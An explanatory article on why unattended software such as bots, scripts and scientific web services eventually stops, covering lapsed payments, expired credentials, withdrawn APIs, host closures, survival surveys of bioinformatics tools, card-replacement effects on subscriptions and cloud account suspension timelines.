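# How abandoned automation stops: unpaid bills, withdrawn interfaces and expired credentials

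## What an unattended program depends on

Abandoned automation is software that is still set to run although nobody watches it, repairs it or would notice if it stopped. Typical examples are a script that copies files every night, an account that posts to a social network on a timer, and a rented server that nobody has logged into for years. A program's operator is the person or organisation that set it running and could repair or stop it. Abandonment depends on the operator, so a program can become abandoned without any change to its code. For example, a script may count as maintained in March and abandoned in April because the one employee who read its error messages has changed jobs.

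Unattended programs sometimes stop long after anyone last thought about them. A plausible explanation is that something they rely on lapses, such as a payment, an account, a certificate or an interface. Even a very small program has several such dependencies, which are things outside the program that must keep working for it to run. It is unclear whether lapsed dependencies cause most stops, because there seems to be no complete count of the causes.

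### Running, working and being of use

A program can run without doing its task, or do its task without being useful to anyone. Both happen on GitHub Actions, a service of the code-hosting site GitHub that runs automated jobs, called workflows, on a timer or whenever someone changes a project's code. *Stuck on Red?* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues, 2026) examined 30.9 million runs over 238 days and found that 6.0 per cent of workflows failed on every run. The median number of runs for these workflows was only five, so the figure does not describe years of futile running.

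In the same data, some scheduled workflows kept failing for over a week, and in 74.4 per cent of those episodes developers added new code to the project while the timed job stayed broken. GitHub sends the failure notice only to the person who last changed the schedule, and only if that person has opted in. Once that person has left, a job can be abandoned even though the project is still active.

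A program does not have to be useful to keep running. Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman (2026), in *Beyond the YAML File*, quote a remark about one project's test-coverage failures: "I have not looked at the results in years". Such neglect does not itself stop a program, because its hosting charges and the validity of its password do not depend on whether it is useful.

A lack of visible activity is poor evidence that a program has stopped. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes accounts that posted messages to push a fake trend and deleted them immediately. Many seemed to have stopped tweeting long ago but were still taking part in attacks. These bots had active operators, so they were not abandoned, but an outside observer could easily have assumed they had stopped.

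### One small bot, from timer to post

atproto's *Build an Agent*, a tutorial for the protocol underneath the social network Bluesky, contains a bot about as simple as a bot can be. Every three hours it posts a smiling emoji.

The program starts each run with a timer, set by one line in cron notation (a Unix format for schedules) to fire at the start of every third hour. Because the timer is inside the program, the program has to stay in memory all the time, and a restart of the machine ends it unless something launches it again. Other operators leave the timing to an outside service and must follow its rules. GitHub, for instance, disables scheduled workflows in a public repository (a project's stored files and their history) after 60 days without activity there. A bot that only posts to Bluesky changes nothing in its own repository, so the 60 days run from the operator's last edit.

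The program also needs a host computer. The tutorial suggests the operator's own machine or a platform such as Fly.io, which rents out servers. A bot on a home machine depends on one person's living arrangements. Geiger (2014), in *Bots, bespoke code, and the materiality of software platforms*, describes his own Wikipedia bot, AfDStatBot, which ran on a desktop computer in a small apartment in Washington.

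Someone has to pay for either kind of host. For a rented server, that is usually the holder of the card the provider has on file, and for a home machine it is whoever pays for the electricity and internet connection. Many providers allow a grace period between a missed payment or renewal and the irreversible loss of the service. If a program draws on a prepaid balance, its runway is how long it can keep paying from its reserves at its present income and costs.

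The bot also depends on Node.js, the runtime that executes its code, in version 18 or later, and on libraries that other people wrote, including one for the timer and one for logging in. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) explains that because libraries rely on other libraries, a change in one can spread to applications whose developers had no part in it. Copies already installed on an untouched machine stay as they are, but problems arise when a host upgrades the machine or reinstalls everything. The recommended code for this bot has already changed. An earlier official tutorial, Bluesky's *Bots*, logs in through a different library. The older code may still work, but new instructions no longer use it.

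The bot must log in to post, which requires a credential, meaning a password, key, token or certificate that proves a program may use a service. The operator generates an app password for this program alone and stores it in a settings file with the account name and the server's address. Bluesky exchanges that password for an access token that soon expires. The bot therefore keeps needing new tokens, and each one depends on a long-lived password that somebody could revoke. The connection also relies on a certificate, a signed, dated file that proves the identity of a server or a software publisher. Bluesky is responsible for renewing the server's certificate, and the bot's operator cannot control whether it does.

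The program then sends the post as a request containing a text and a timestamp. The request has to fit Bluesky's API (application programming interface), the set of requests through which one program uses another. A provider normally announces in advance that it will withdraw an API, which is called deprecation, and later shuts the API down, which is called retirement.

The tutorial then turns the bot into an AI agent that checks for mentions every minute and replies with text from a language model. This requires a second account, key and API, and the code names one particular model. It also adds an inference cost, the charge for each use of the model beyond what a free plan covers.

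If any of these fails, the script at best prints an error to its console. It has no code to send the operator a message.

### When the foundations move

Programmers have long used the term "software rot" for the tendency of unmaintained software to stop working eventually. In *Sustainable software and reproducible research*, Hinsen (2017), a researcher at the French research organisation CNRS, objected that software fails because the things it depends on change, not because its code decays. He called this "software collapse" and compared it to an earthquake destroying a house.

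He described scientific software as a stack of four layers: general infrastructure such as operating systems and compilers, then scientific libraries, then the tools of one discipline, and on top the scripts written for a single project. A change in any lower layer can break the layers above it. The top layer is the most exposed because almost nobody maintains it after the project ends. *Addressing Research Software Sustainability via Institutes* (2021) adds hardware to the foundations and notes that much research software comes from students and postdocs who will eventually move on.

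Environmental decay, a broader term than Hinsen's, means failure caused by changes outside a program while its own code stays the same. It includes failures caused by cancelled cards and closed accounts as well as new compilers. Hinsen listed four ways to deal with unstable dependencies: accept a short life, repair the software continually, make it robust to changes in what it depends on, or build on stable foundations. He knew of no proven technique for making software robust in this way. Continual repair needs an operator, so an abandoned program has to rely on whatever stability its foundations had when its operator left.

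A program can start failing even when its own code has not changed. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues studied failing streaks, meaning unbroken series of failed runs between two successes, and found that 33.8 per cent began with no change to the repository. Among streaks that started on a schedule, the share was 68.7 per cent. Some of these failures came from tests that pass and fail at random on identical code, rather than from changes in the environment. In addition, 27.0 per cent of all streaks both began and ended without any change to the repository, so an unattended program would have recovered from them by trying again.

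In the smaller, dangerous group, which made up 6.8 per cent of streaks, the failure began with no change to the repository and ended only after someone had changed something. This suggests, but does not prove, that an outside event broke the workflow and a person had to fix it. Retrying also works less often as failures accumulate. The next run on unchanged code succeeded 57.7 per cent of the time after one failure, but only 3.5 per cent after six or more. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues drew on public projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) and 300 commits (saved changes), so these rates come from software that people maintain. They show how often outside problems arise, but give little evidence of what happens when nobody responds.

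### Known dates, unknown dates and decisions

Some failures have dates that can be known in advance. A payment card shows its expiry month, a certificate states its last valid day, and the deadline under GitHub's 60-day rule can be calculated. A program may keep running after its payment card expires, because card networks run account updaters, services that send a replaced card's new details to merchants that hold the old ones. Other failures cannot be dated in advance, such as those that occur when a provider changes its terms, raises its prices or goes out of business. A deliberate shutdown differs from both kinds of failure because somebody decides that the program should end, so it is evidence of the operator's wishes and not of decay.

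When a host decides to close, the programs that depend on it can fail. botsin.space was a server for bots on Mastodon, a social network made up of many independently run servers. Its owner launched it in 2017, and by his count it grew to a few thousand active accounts that had produced about 32 million posts. Donations never covered the costs. In the closure announcement, he explained that a recent upgrade of the Mastodon software had slowed the server badly and that the only real fix was to spend a lot of money on hardware. So the host was also harmed by a change in software it depended on. According to muffinlabs' *botsin.space postmortem* (2024), he stopped the server from accepting new posts on 16 December 2024. He had turned down offers to take it over, partly because he did not want to hand over the bot owners' private data.

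His deliberate shutdown left the bots without a host, which no bot's operator could have predicted a year earlier. The announcement gave the failure a known date, at least for operators who read announcements. Mastodon (2024) reminded them to look for another server, but a bot with no operator had nobody to move it.

### The arithmetic of several small risks

Several modest risks together give an unattended program a short life. The yearly chances in this table are invented and only illustrate how the risks combine.

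| Dependency | Typical lapse | Date known beforehand? | Invented chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Card expires, balance runs out | Usually | 25% |
| Host | Provider closes, someone unplugs the machine | Rarely | 10% |
| Credentials | Key expires, someone revokes a password | Sometimes | 20% |
| API | Provider withdraws it or changes its terms | Only after notice | 15% |
| Runtime and libraries | An upgrade removes something the code needs | Sometimes | 10% |

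Engineers would treat such a bot as a series system. In that model, which NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* outlines in the US standards institute's handbook, the first component to fail stops the whole, the failures are independent of one another, and nobody repairs anything. The chance of surviving a year is then the product of the five separate chances of survival:

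0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.41

About 41 per cent of such bots are still running after a year. Their hazard rate, the chance that a program still running stops within the next period, is therefore about 59 per cent a year, although no single dependency has more than a one-in-four chance of failing in that time. If the risk is steady, the share surviving after *t* years is 0.41 to the power *t*, so half the bots have stopped after about nine months and 17 per cent remain after two years. Removing the largest risk, by having a payer who never fails, raises first-year survival only to 55 per cent and moves the halfway point to about fourteen months. An operator who makes repairs improves survival far more, because a bot can then resume after a failure.

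The model is misleading partly because it treats failures with fixed dates as random. Suppose every card lasts four years and the bots' cards are spread evenly over that period. A quarter of the cards expire in the first year, as in the table. But after four years all the original cards have expired, whereas a constant random risk of 25 per cent a year would leave 32 per cent of them working. The difference is greater for a single bot, whose card has no risk of expiring until one particular month, and then a very large one.

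Dependencies can also fail together. For a single bot, this means that multiplying the separate survival probabilities can understate its chance of survival. If the host fails only when a bill goes unpaid, the payer's 25 per cent risk already includes the host's 10 per cent, and the bot's chance of surviving the year rises from 41 to 46 per cent. Across many bots, a shared dependency can cause a common-mode failure, in which one event stops many programs at once. If a thousand bots run on one server that has a 10 per cent chance of closing each year, the average loss is a hundred bots a year, as it would be on a thousand separate servers, but all the losses come together in about one year in ten.

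### Why so little evidence survives

It is difficult to replace the invented figures with real ones because a stopped script usually leaves no record of why it stopped. Its logs are lost with the machine that held them, or a provider deletes them. The logs that Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues sampled are kept for 90 days. Because the program is unattended, the person who could explain the failure isn't watching when it happens.

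AfDStatBot is a rare case in which the cause of the stoppage is known, and only because its operator, Geiger, later wrote about it. The bot tracked 23,240 Wikipedia articles that editors had proposed for deletion. Its public traces show that it recorded the last one at 5:30 pm on 1 June 2009 and never logged in again. The dependency that failed was its host, a desktop computer in Geiger's apartment. He unplugged it while moving out after a break-up, on the day the lease ended. He had already finished the thesis he built the bot for, and he is not sure he even remembered that it was running. A stranger reading only the public traces might have guessed at an expired password or a changed API.

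Outsiders often cannot tell whether a silent program has been abandoned. *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of 'Star Wars' botnet in Twitter* (2017) describes a large group of accounts that had been silent for years. The paper considers whether the bots' operator had forgotten them or lost the credentials, but finds it more likely that the accounts were being kept for sale or were already in use as fake followers, which would produce no tweets.

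Abandoned programs that still run are just as hard to count, because nobody reports that a script ran as usual. Published cases tend to be those in which many programs stopped on the same day or someone suffered a loss. They therefore overrepresent large failures with a shared cause compared with cases such as a single unplugged desktop computer, which makes any claim that most abandoned programs end in one particular way uncertain. Better figures exist for programs with a published address that anyone can test years later, such as many scientific web services.

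## How long scientific web services last

Biologists often publish software as a web page. A visitor pastes in a protein sequence, for example, and a server at the researchers' university analyses it and returns the result. The article introducing the tool gives its address, and several groups of researchers have later checked which of these addresses still respond.

### What counted as available

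Kern, Fehlmann and Keller (2020) ran the largest test, described in *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services*. They searched PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, for articles from 2010 onwards that mentioned a web server or web service and gave its address. Removing duplicates and false hits left 2,396 tools. On 133 days between April and August 2020, a script tried to download each tool's front page, with a limit of 30 seconds. A tool counted as unavailable if the server returned an error or the page contained one of 44 phrases such as "has been discontinued". If any other page loaded, the tool counted as available, whether or not its analysis worked.

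By this test, 31 per cent of the tools were available every day, 48.4 per cent on some days and 20.6 per cent never. The typical outage in the middle group lasted one day, and most of these tools were not shutting down permanently. Few tools worked on between a quarter and three-quarters of the days. On an average day, 74 per cent of all tools responded.

More than 90 per cent of the tools from 2019 and 2020 were reachable, compared with about 50 per cent of those from 2010. Between those years, the share fell almost linearly with age.

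Kern and colleagues also tried to revive some of the youngest failures by emailing the developers of 47 tools from 2019 and 2020 that had not worked once in the first two weeks. More than half replied, nearly all on the same day, and 14 tools were working again a day after the emails went out. The paper's abstract gives the final share restored as 51.1 per cent, but its discussion attributes only 20 restorations to the emails, which would be 43 per cent. On either figure, developers were still able to repair a good part of the early losses but had not done so before they were contacted.

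### From availability to a hazard rate

If half the tools disappear in ten years and the risk is constant, the hazard rate is 6.7 per cent a year, since 0.933 to the tenth power is about 0.5. The imaginary bot in the previous section had a rate of 59 per cent, partly because it depended on more things. Many web tools only wait for visitors, so they do not have to log in to another company's service, and a university usually provides the machine. Removing the payer, the credentials and the API from the invented table leaves only the host and the libraries, which together give a yearly loss of 19 per cent. That is still almost three times the measured rate, so the invented risks for the host and the libraries were too high for university servers.

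The risk of failure may rise as a tool ages. A straight-line fall from 90 to 50 per cent over about ten years removes four percentage points a year, which is 4.4 per cent of the surviving tools at the start and 7.4 per cent at the end. But Kern and colleagues compared tools of different ages in one summer and did not follow a single group for ten years, so the tools of 2010 may have been less durable from the beginning.

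Older research on ordinary web pages suggests that the risk of a page disappearing falls over time. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) summarises a study by Koehler, who estimated that a random page had a half-life of about two years, or an annual hazard rate of 29 per cent. Losses levelled off after four years, when about 67 per cent of the addresses had gone. Losses would level off like this in a mixed collection if the fragile pages disappeared first.

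There seems to be no full repeat of the 2020 survey, but two later works come close. *Aviator* (Fehlmann, Kern and colleagues, 2021) described a monitor that visited 9,417 scientific websites twice a day and classed a site as offline after 14 consecutive days without access. In April 2021, 17 of 67 tools (25 per cent) for studying the targets of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, were offline. On the first day of the 2020 survey, 25.7 per cent of tools failed.

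In 2024, Schreiber, Czauderna and colleagues rechecked a list of 174 tools for biological networks that some of them had compiled in 2009 (*Sustainable software development in science*, 2025). They could no longer find 89, but 36 of those had already gone by 2009, so 53 of the remaining 138 disappeared in 15 years. The comparison follows one group of tools over time, so differences between generations of tools cannot distort it. However, only 13 of the 174 were web-based, and the others could count as available if a download still worked. A file on a server needs much less maintenance than a program that has to run there. The team also found 35 tools that were still available but had not been updated in the past five years, including 30 that had not been updated for a decade or more.

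*Computational Biology Resources Lack Persistence and Usability* (Veretnik, Fink and Bourne, 2008) found 14 per cent of web servers inactive four years after publication. Attwood and colleagues found that over 60 per cent of the databases in one catalogue were dead after 18 years, according to *Beyond blast*, an article on web resources for microbiologists. They counted a database as dead if its server did not respond or its search no longer worked. For the web as a whole, Pew Research Center (2024) found that a quarter of the pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were inaccessible by October 2023. Among pages collected in 2013, 38 per cent were inaccessible, according to IFLScience's *Digital decay has claimed nearly 40 percent of webpages from 2013*.

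The last column of the table converts each loss into the constant yearly rate that would produce it.

| Source | Sample | Loss | Hazard rate if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veretnik and colleagues | Web servers, four years after publication | 14% | 3.7% |
| Kern and colleagues | Tools published in 2010, tested in 2020 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| Attwood and colleagues, cited in *Beyond blast* | Databases, 1997 to 2015 | Over 60% | Over 5.0% |
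| Schreiber and colleagues | Network tools, 2009 to 2024 | 38% | 3.2% |
| Pew Research Center | Web pages from 2013, checked in 2023 | 38% | 4.7% |

### Pages that load and tools that work

A page can load even though the program behind it has failed. Schultheiss, Münch and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence and Availability of Web Services in Computational Biology*, tested for this by hand. In 2009 and 2010 they made several visits to 927 services from the special issues on web servers that *Nucleic Acids Research* published between 2003 and 2009. They found 72 per cent at the published address. Even after a search by name, 9 per cent were completely unavailable, and the rest had moved.

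Losses can look larger than they are when services move to a new address. Only 53 per cent of the services from the 2003 issue were still at their original address, although that issue contained some of the best-known tools in the field. Kern and colleagues therefore excluded 185 tools that had changed address without a new publication announcing it.

Schultheiss and colleagues then ran the services on example data or standard file types. They confirmed that 45 per cent of all services worked and 13 per cent did not. They could not fairly test 33 per cent, mostly for lack of example data. So 22 per cent of the services that loaded and could be tested were broken. If the same share applied to the tools of 2010 in the later survey, about 39 per cent would still have worked after ten years, and the hazard rate would rise from 6.7 to about 9 per cent. This estimate is rough because the earlier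 services were at most about seven years old and the journal had selected them for quality.

It is difficult to test automatically whether a scientific web service still works. Fehlmann and colleagues let developers add a small piece of code to their tool. The monitor sends this code a number and checks that it returns the sum of the digits. A correct answer proves that the server can still run code, which a working front page does not, but the scientific analysis could still be broken.

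### How many of the survivors had nobody looking after them

None of these surveys recorded which tools still had an operator, so their hazard rates combine maintained and abandoned software. Schultheiss and colleagues came closest by writing to 872 authors, of whom 274 replied. According to the paper's abstract, 78 per cent of respondents said that only students and researchers without permanent posts had developed their service, but the body of the paper gives 58 per cent without explaining the difference. For 24 per cent of services, there was no plan for maintenance after the developers left. These answers suggest that abandonment was common, but they describe intentions and cover fewer than a third of the authors contacted.

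Maintained tools could account for many of the survivors. If operators looked after 40 per cent of the 2010 tools for the whole decade and all of those survived, the surviving half would include only 10 of every 60 unattended tools. That implies a hazard rate of about 16 per cent a year, so unattended tools would still typically last almost four years. But if only 39 per cent of all the tools worked, as estimated above, every working tool could have been a maintained one. The surveys are therefore good evidence that unattended pages can stay online for years, but much weaker evidence that unattended programs keep working.

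Citation counts also suggest that survival is linked to attention. Among tools published from 2010 to 2012, those that Kern and colleagues reached at least once had about five times as many citations on average as those they never reached. The researchers leave open whether popularity leads to better maintenance or maintenance brings citations. A popular tool also has users who may complain when it fails. Yet 70 tools from the same years were still available with fewer than ten citations each. These are the most likely to have survived without much attention, although a small tool can have a careful owner.

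Research institutions hosted 71.6 per cent of these tools. This gives the tools an advantage over a bot on a rented server, because an institution can go on paying for a machine that nobody uses. The 13.8 per cent on commercial cloud services had similar availability, even though an unpaid bill could end them. That would count against the importance of billing if researchers had paid for the cloud servers personally, but the survey did not cover who paid.

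### What is known about causes

Explanations for these losses are mostly guesses. Veretnik and colleagues speculated that funding had ended, the responsible people had left or the laboratory had lost interest. Kern and colleagues received explanations from some of the authors they emailed, but reported only that all but one of the explanations were unrelated to COVID-19.

A tool's web address may indicate how likely it is to last. In the 2020 survey, only 31 of 68 tools with a bare numerical address were reachable, as were 20 of 37 that ran from a home directory, the storage area of one person's user account. Both arrangements tie a tool to one machine or one employee, so the tool may fail when the university replaces the machine or closes the account. Another possible explanation is that these tools were older or less carefully built.

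Few closures have a stated cause, and even a stated cause can be vague. *CGG toolkit* describes a server at the European Bioinformatics Institute that offered genome-analysis tools from 1997 to 2008. The group that ran it existed only until 2005, and "hardware and other changes" forced the server to close three years later.

*Reusability Challenges of Scientific Workflows* (2023) gives a more exact count for saved workflows, which are lists of analysis steps that run on a shared platform called Galaxy. In a manual check, 12.38 per cent of workflows relied on at least one tool that Galaxy had removed, while only 0.77 per cent had missing or incorrect settings, a fault in the workflow itself. The removed tools are direct evidence of environmental decay, but the check could not find hosting or payment failures because a saved workflow has no server or bill of its own.

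IFLScience reports that 16 per cent of the ordinary web pages in Pew Research Center's sample had vanished from sites that still existed, and another 9 per cent had gone because the whole domain no longer existed. The 9 per cent would include pages lost when a domain registration expired, as well as pages on sites that their owners closed on purpose.

### A register of disabled artworks

One register, the *Net Art Extinction Timeline* from the ZKM Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe, does sort failures by type. It lists events that broke digital artworks which depend on browsers or online services. Its 65 entries, two of which repeat others, include the end of free access to Twitter's API in 2023. Many concern browsers that dropped a feature or a plugin. In those cases the artwork's server may run as before while visitors see nothing, because the software that failed is on their computers.

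The register is weak evidence. ZKM's *AI Transparency* says that a language model drafted the entries labelled "AI-researched", that no human expert has yet verified them, and that their dates and attributions may be wrong. The Twitter entry, ZKM's *Free X/Twitter API access ends*, has this label. It rates the damage to Pentametron, a bot that read and reposted tweets, as "Total loss" but gives the bot's current status as "Unknown". The accompanying statement that bots often need paid access is an inference from the new rules, not an observation that this bot stopped.

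The entries also don't show how common each cause is. Thirty-nine of them give no number of affected artworks, although some mention particular works in their descriptions. The other 26 count 67 links between an event and an artwork, and only three of those links belong to the single entry for expired domains, unrenewed hosting and lost credentials. That share, about 4 per cent, is not a reliable estimate of how many failures such lapses cause, because the register follows changes such as API shutdowns and plugin withdrawals, which companies usually announce. According to the entry on lapsed domains, they often produce only a "silent" 404, the error code for a missing page.

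## What happens to a forgotten subscription when the card is replaced

Hosting plans and domain registrations often renew through automatic monthly or yearly charges to a stored card. There seems to be no public count of how often these charges fail on unmonitored accounts. The closest evidence comes from consumer subscriptions, which many people pay for without thinking until their bank sends a new card.

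### Replacement as a natural experiment

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses transaction records from a large US card network for August 2017 to December 2021. It covers ten subscription services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, each averaging at least 500,000 monthly subscribers in the data. It labels the services A to J because the agreement with the data provider did not allow naming them.

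A subscriber who does nothing keeps paying while the stored card is valid, but usually loses the subscription once the card is replaced. The new card has a different expiry date and security code, and sometimes a different number, so the service usually needs the new details. The date of replacement has little to do with whether someone still values the service, so replacement works as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's situation almost at random.

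The researchers could link each old card to its replacement because both belonged to one account. They chose accounts whose card changed exactly once between July 2018 and January 2021, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the person subscribed. This left 635,021 account-service pairs. For each group of people who joined a service in the same month, they calculated the retention rate, the share of the original group still paying.

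Over the two months around a card replacement, an average of 8 per cent of the original subscribers left per month, compared with 2 per cent in other months. This adds up to about 16 per cent over the two months, instead of the usual 4. The period is two months long because the data did not show exactly when a card changed. Service I lost more than 30 per cent of its subscribers at replacement, but only about 1 per cent of the original group per month at other times.

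Some people may have moved their subscription to another card instead of dropping it. Einav and colleagues could not observe such moves because they could not link different accounts held by the same person. But people quickly went back to using the account after the card was replaced. Monthly transactions fell from 44.2 to 36.8 in the month of replacement and recovered to 42.1 two months later, and grocery purchases recovered completely. A large shift to other cards therefore seems unlikely. However, about 20 per cent of all accounts that stopped paying a service for at least two months came back to it within the study period.

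*Inactive Consumers in Subscription Markets* (Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, 2022) found a similar effect in three years of payments for about 117,000 subscriptions. Subscribers whose card payment was rejected were 70 per cent more likely to let the subscription end. After 1,000 days, 14 per cent of the subscriptions with a rejected payment were still active, compared with about 32 per cent of the others. If the risk of ending was constant, 51 per cent of the remaining subscriptions in the first group ended each year, and 34 per cent in the second. Lack of money might cause both rejections and cancellations, but in a separate survey poorer households did not report more rejections than richer ones.

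### How often subscribers make a decision

To explain the sudden drop, Einav and colleagues built a model of a subscriber's monthly choice. They defined v(t) as the value of the service to the subscriber in month t, minus its price. It changes according to

v(t) = ρ · v(t−1) + ε(t)

where ρ determines how much of last month's value carries over and ε(t) is a random change. In an ordinary month, the subscriber pays attention with probability λ. An attentive subscriber cancels if v(t) is below zero, and an inattentive one renews regardless. In the month of replacement, the researchers set λ to 1 because the service asks for new card details.

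The estimated values are those that best reproduce the observed retention curves. A low λ produces a nearly flat curve with a steep drop when the card is replaced, while a high λ produces a steady decline with only a small drop at replacement. The average estimate of λ was 0.18. The last column of the table shows the average number of months between decisions, which is 1 divided by λ.

| Service | Monthly loss around replacement | Monthly loss otherwise | Attention (λ) | Months between decisions |
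|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 22 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.090 | 11 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.180 | 5.6 |
| J | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.288 | 3.5 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.502 | 2.0 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 8.6 |

Inattentive subscribers can keep paying for years. Einav and colleagues simulated ten years in which no card was replaced. At service I, subscribers who would eventually have cancelled if fully attentive paid for an average of 54.7 months, compared with 3.9 months with full attention.

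A second model fitted the data about equally well for half the services and slightly worse for the rest. In it, subscribers notice everything but find cancelling a nuisance, so they cancel only when keeping the service would be worse than the trouble of cancelling it. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, but they call their evidence circumstantial.

### An owner who never looks

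An absent owner is the limiting case, with λ at zero in every ordinary month, so the charge renews however useless the subscription has become. The model's assumption of full attention at replacement fails here, because this owner does not see the request for new details. Without those details, the service has no valid card to charge, and the payments stop. The second model gives the same result if acting is prohibitively difficult, because the owner never cancels before the replacement and never renews after it.

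This is an inference from the models, since Einav and colleagues did not observe any absent owners. Their sample would have excluded the clearest cases, because every account had to show at least one transaction in each of 25 months. If a forgotten subscription was an account's only activity, the account dropped out of the sample as soon as the charge stopped. They also left out business and prepaid cards, although companies may well use business cards to pay for servers.

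If the inference is right, the card's expiry date limits how long forgotten payments can continue. If an operator disappears at a random point in a four-year card's life, the card has an average of two years left before it expires. The charge may stop sooner, because banks also issue new numbers when a card is lost or stolen, when a customer switches to a different type of card, or when they sell their card business to another bank.

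Regulation could shorten the period further. In the inattention model, making subscribers confirm their choice every six months removed 45 per cent of the extra revenue that services earn from inattention. For an absent owner, such a rule would end every covered charge within six months. The US Federal Trade Commission's "click-to-cancel" rule would only have made cancelling as simple as signing up, so charges would have continued if nobody tried to cancel. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, according to Merchant Advisory Group's *Fed Spotlights Pay-by-Bank While FTC Rule Is Vacated* (2025).

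### How new details reach the merchant

Account updaters can keep a charge going after the card changes, without any action by the owner. Visa's service works in four steps:

1. The bank that issued the card reports the new number or expiry date to Visa. According to Visa's *VAU Issuer Services*, participating banks must do this within two business days of the change, but only once the account is "live" and can approve payments with the new details.
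2. The merchant asks for updates to its stored cards, usually through its acquirer, the company that handles its card payments.
3. Visa checks its database and returns a new number, a new expiry date, a notice that the account has closed, or a recommendation to contact the cardholder.
4. The merchant corrects its billing records, which Visa expects within five days, and charges the new card.

Mastercard's *Automatic Billing Updater* also lets registered merchants subscribe to a card number and receive notice when the bank changes it, so they don't have to ask each time.

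The hosting and domain company GoDaddy is also enrolled in both the Visa and Mastercard updaters, according to its *About credit card Account Updater programs*. When it receives new card details, it updates the customer's payment profile and attempts the charge. American Express matches the old card to the new one internally and processes the payment without sending GoDaddy the new number.

Cardholders are often enrolled by default. USSFCU's *Visa Account Updater FAQ* says the credit union automatically enrols all consumer and business debit cards. FSB's *Mastercard Automatic Billing Updater FAQs* says Mastercard requires the service for all consumer and business credit and debit cards. Updaters can therefore also keep charges going on the business cards that Einav and colleagues excluded.

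A charge can move to the replacement card whether or not the owner wants it. American Banker's *Fraud charges hit replacement cards, frustrating consumers* reports that fraudulent charges appeared on people's new cards.

### Which charges the updaters miss

An updater works only if both the bank and the merchant take part. Novo's *Will recurring payments transfer to my replacement credit card?*, updated in June 2026, tells customers that they must give each merchant their new card details because payments do not move automatically. USSFCU warns that not all merchants take part. Cardholders can also opt out. When a Visa cardholder has done so, Adyen's *Batch Account Updater* returns a status telling the merchant to contact the cardholder, which does not help if that person has gone.

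The new details can also arrive too late. CyberSource's *Terms of Use* require merchants that bill monthly to request updates at least every 180 days, so a merchant that does only the minimum could attempt several payments with an old card. PayPal's *Account Updater* makes requests more often, asking for new details when a card has expired or is about to, or when a recurring payment is due within two weeks.

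When the owner is absent, the main obstacle to further payments may be that the replacement card must be activated. First National Bank Alaska's *How do I opt out of the Automatic Billing Updater service?* says that the bank's new card details go to merchants when the customer activates the replacement card. In a statement quoted by Lifehacker Australia, Visa once said that banks could choose to send the details either on activation or within two business days of the change, but that no payments could go through before activation. If that is still true, a subscription ends if the owner never activates the new card, even when the bank and the merchant both use an updater.

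When a bank does not properly report a card's new expiry date, Visa can correct its records in some regions, including North America, if it finds an approved in-person chip payment made with the new date. This does not help when the card's owner is absent, because someone has to use the new card in a shop.

A bank's mistake can also block the card update. When one bank buys another's card accounts, it must mark the new numbers as a conversion. Visa warns that it may reject the update if the buying bank fails to do this and the selling bank has reported the old account as closed.

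There seems to be no independent figure for the share of replaced cards that updaters carry over. Einav and colleagues assumed that 25 or 50 per cent of subscribers did not have to make an active decision at replacement, to test how their results would change. Their data suggest a rough ceiling for service I. If more than 30 per cent of its subscribers left at replacement, updaters probably carried over less than 70 per cent of its subscriptions, unless the arrival of a new card prompted people to cancel.

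The Danish survey suggests that many replacements cause no visible trouble. Only 12 per cent of respondents had had a subscription payment rejected in the previous two years, although about half of all four-year cards expire in that time. Updaters may not explain the low figure, because some people enter their new details early, pay by other means or forget that a payment failed.

Even good updater coverage would help the imaginary bot from the first section only modestly. If its 25 per cent yearly payer risk came entirely from card replacement, and updaters moved half of the charges to the new card, that risk would fall to 12.5 per cent. The bot's chance of surviving the year would rise from 41 to 48 per cent.

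### When the payer dies

An account updater cannot detect that a cardholder has died. Visa's list of reasons for a change of card details, which it describes as incomplete, does not include death. What happens to the subscription depends on whether somebody tells the bank about the death and whether the bank then closes the account.

If the bank closes the account, an enrolled merchant can receive a closed-account notice instead of a new card number. Other merchants find out when they next try to charge the card. Visa's response codes for declined payments include 46, "Closed Account". Visa's system also includes a stop notice for a particular merchant, so a relative may be able to stop a single charge while the account stays open, but only if they know the charge exists.

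If nobody tells the bank that the account's owner has died, charges can continue for as long as the account has money or credit, just as they would if the owner were absent. A credit card may stop working well before it expires because nobody pays its monthly bill, unless automatic payments from another account cover it. A debit card linked to a large balance could keep working until it expires. The bank would then send a replacement that the dead owner cannot activate.

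Telling the bank that a cardholder has died can stop a forgotten program years before the card would have expired. A family that closes a dead relative's accounts may cut off payment for a server none of them knew about, and the provider will eventually shut it down if the bill stays unpaid.

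## Unpaid cloud accounts and forgotten servers that are still paid for

When a card fails, a hosting company usually sends warnings and tries the card again before shutting the program down. It deletes the stored data some time later. An owner who comes back before then can pay the bill and restart the program, but an unattended program has nobody to do this, so the shutdown is permanent.

### One unpaid account at Amazon Web Services

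Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and storage and normally bills customers monthly. If the owner of a forgotten bot on AWS has an expired card and no account updater has supplied new details, there seems to be no fixed day on which the bot stops. According to a reply in *Account Suspension Timeline*, a thread on AWS's help forum, AWS generally sends the first email once it has confirmed that a bill is unpaid, and can then suspend the account at any time in the month.

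After suspension, AWS follows a timetable. The owner has 30 days to settle the debt before AWS closes the account. Sixty days later the closure becomes permanent, and AWS deletes the contents. If AWS suspended the account on 1 March, and the owner had also registered a domain name through it, the dates would fall roughly like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | AWS suspends the account and the bot stops |
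| 31 March | AWS closes the account |
| About 5 April | AWS suspends the domain |
| 30 April | Last day to pay the outstanding balance |
| About 5 May | AWS deletes the domain |
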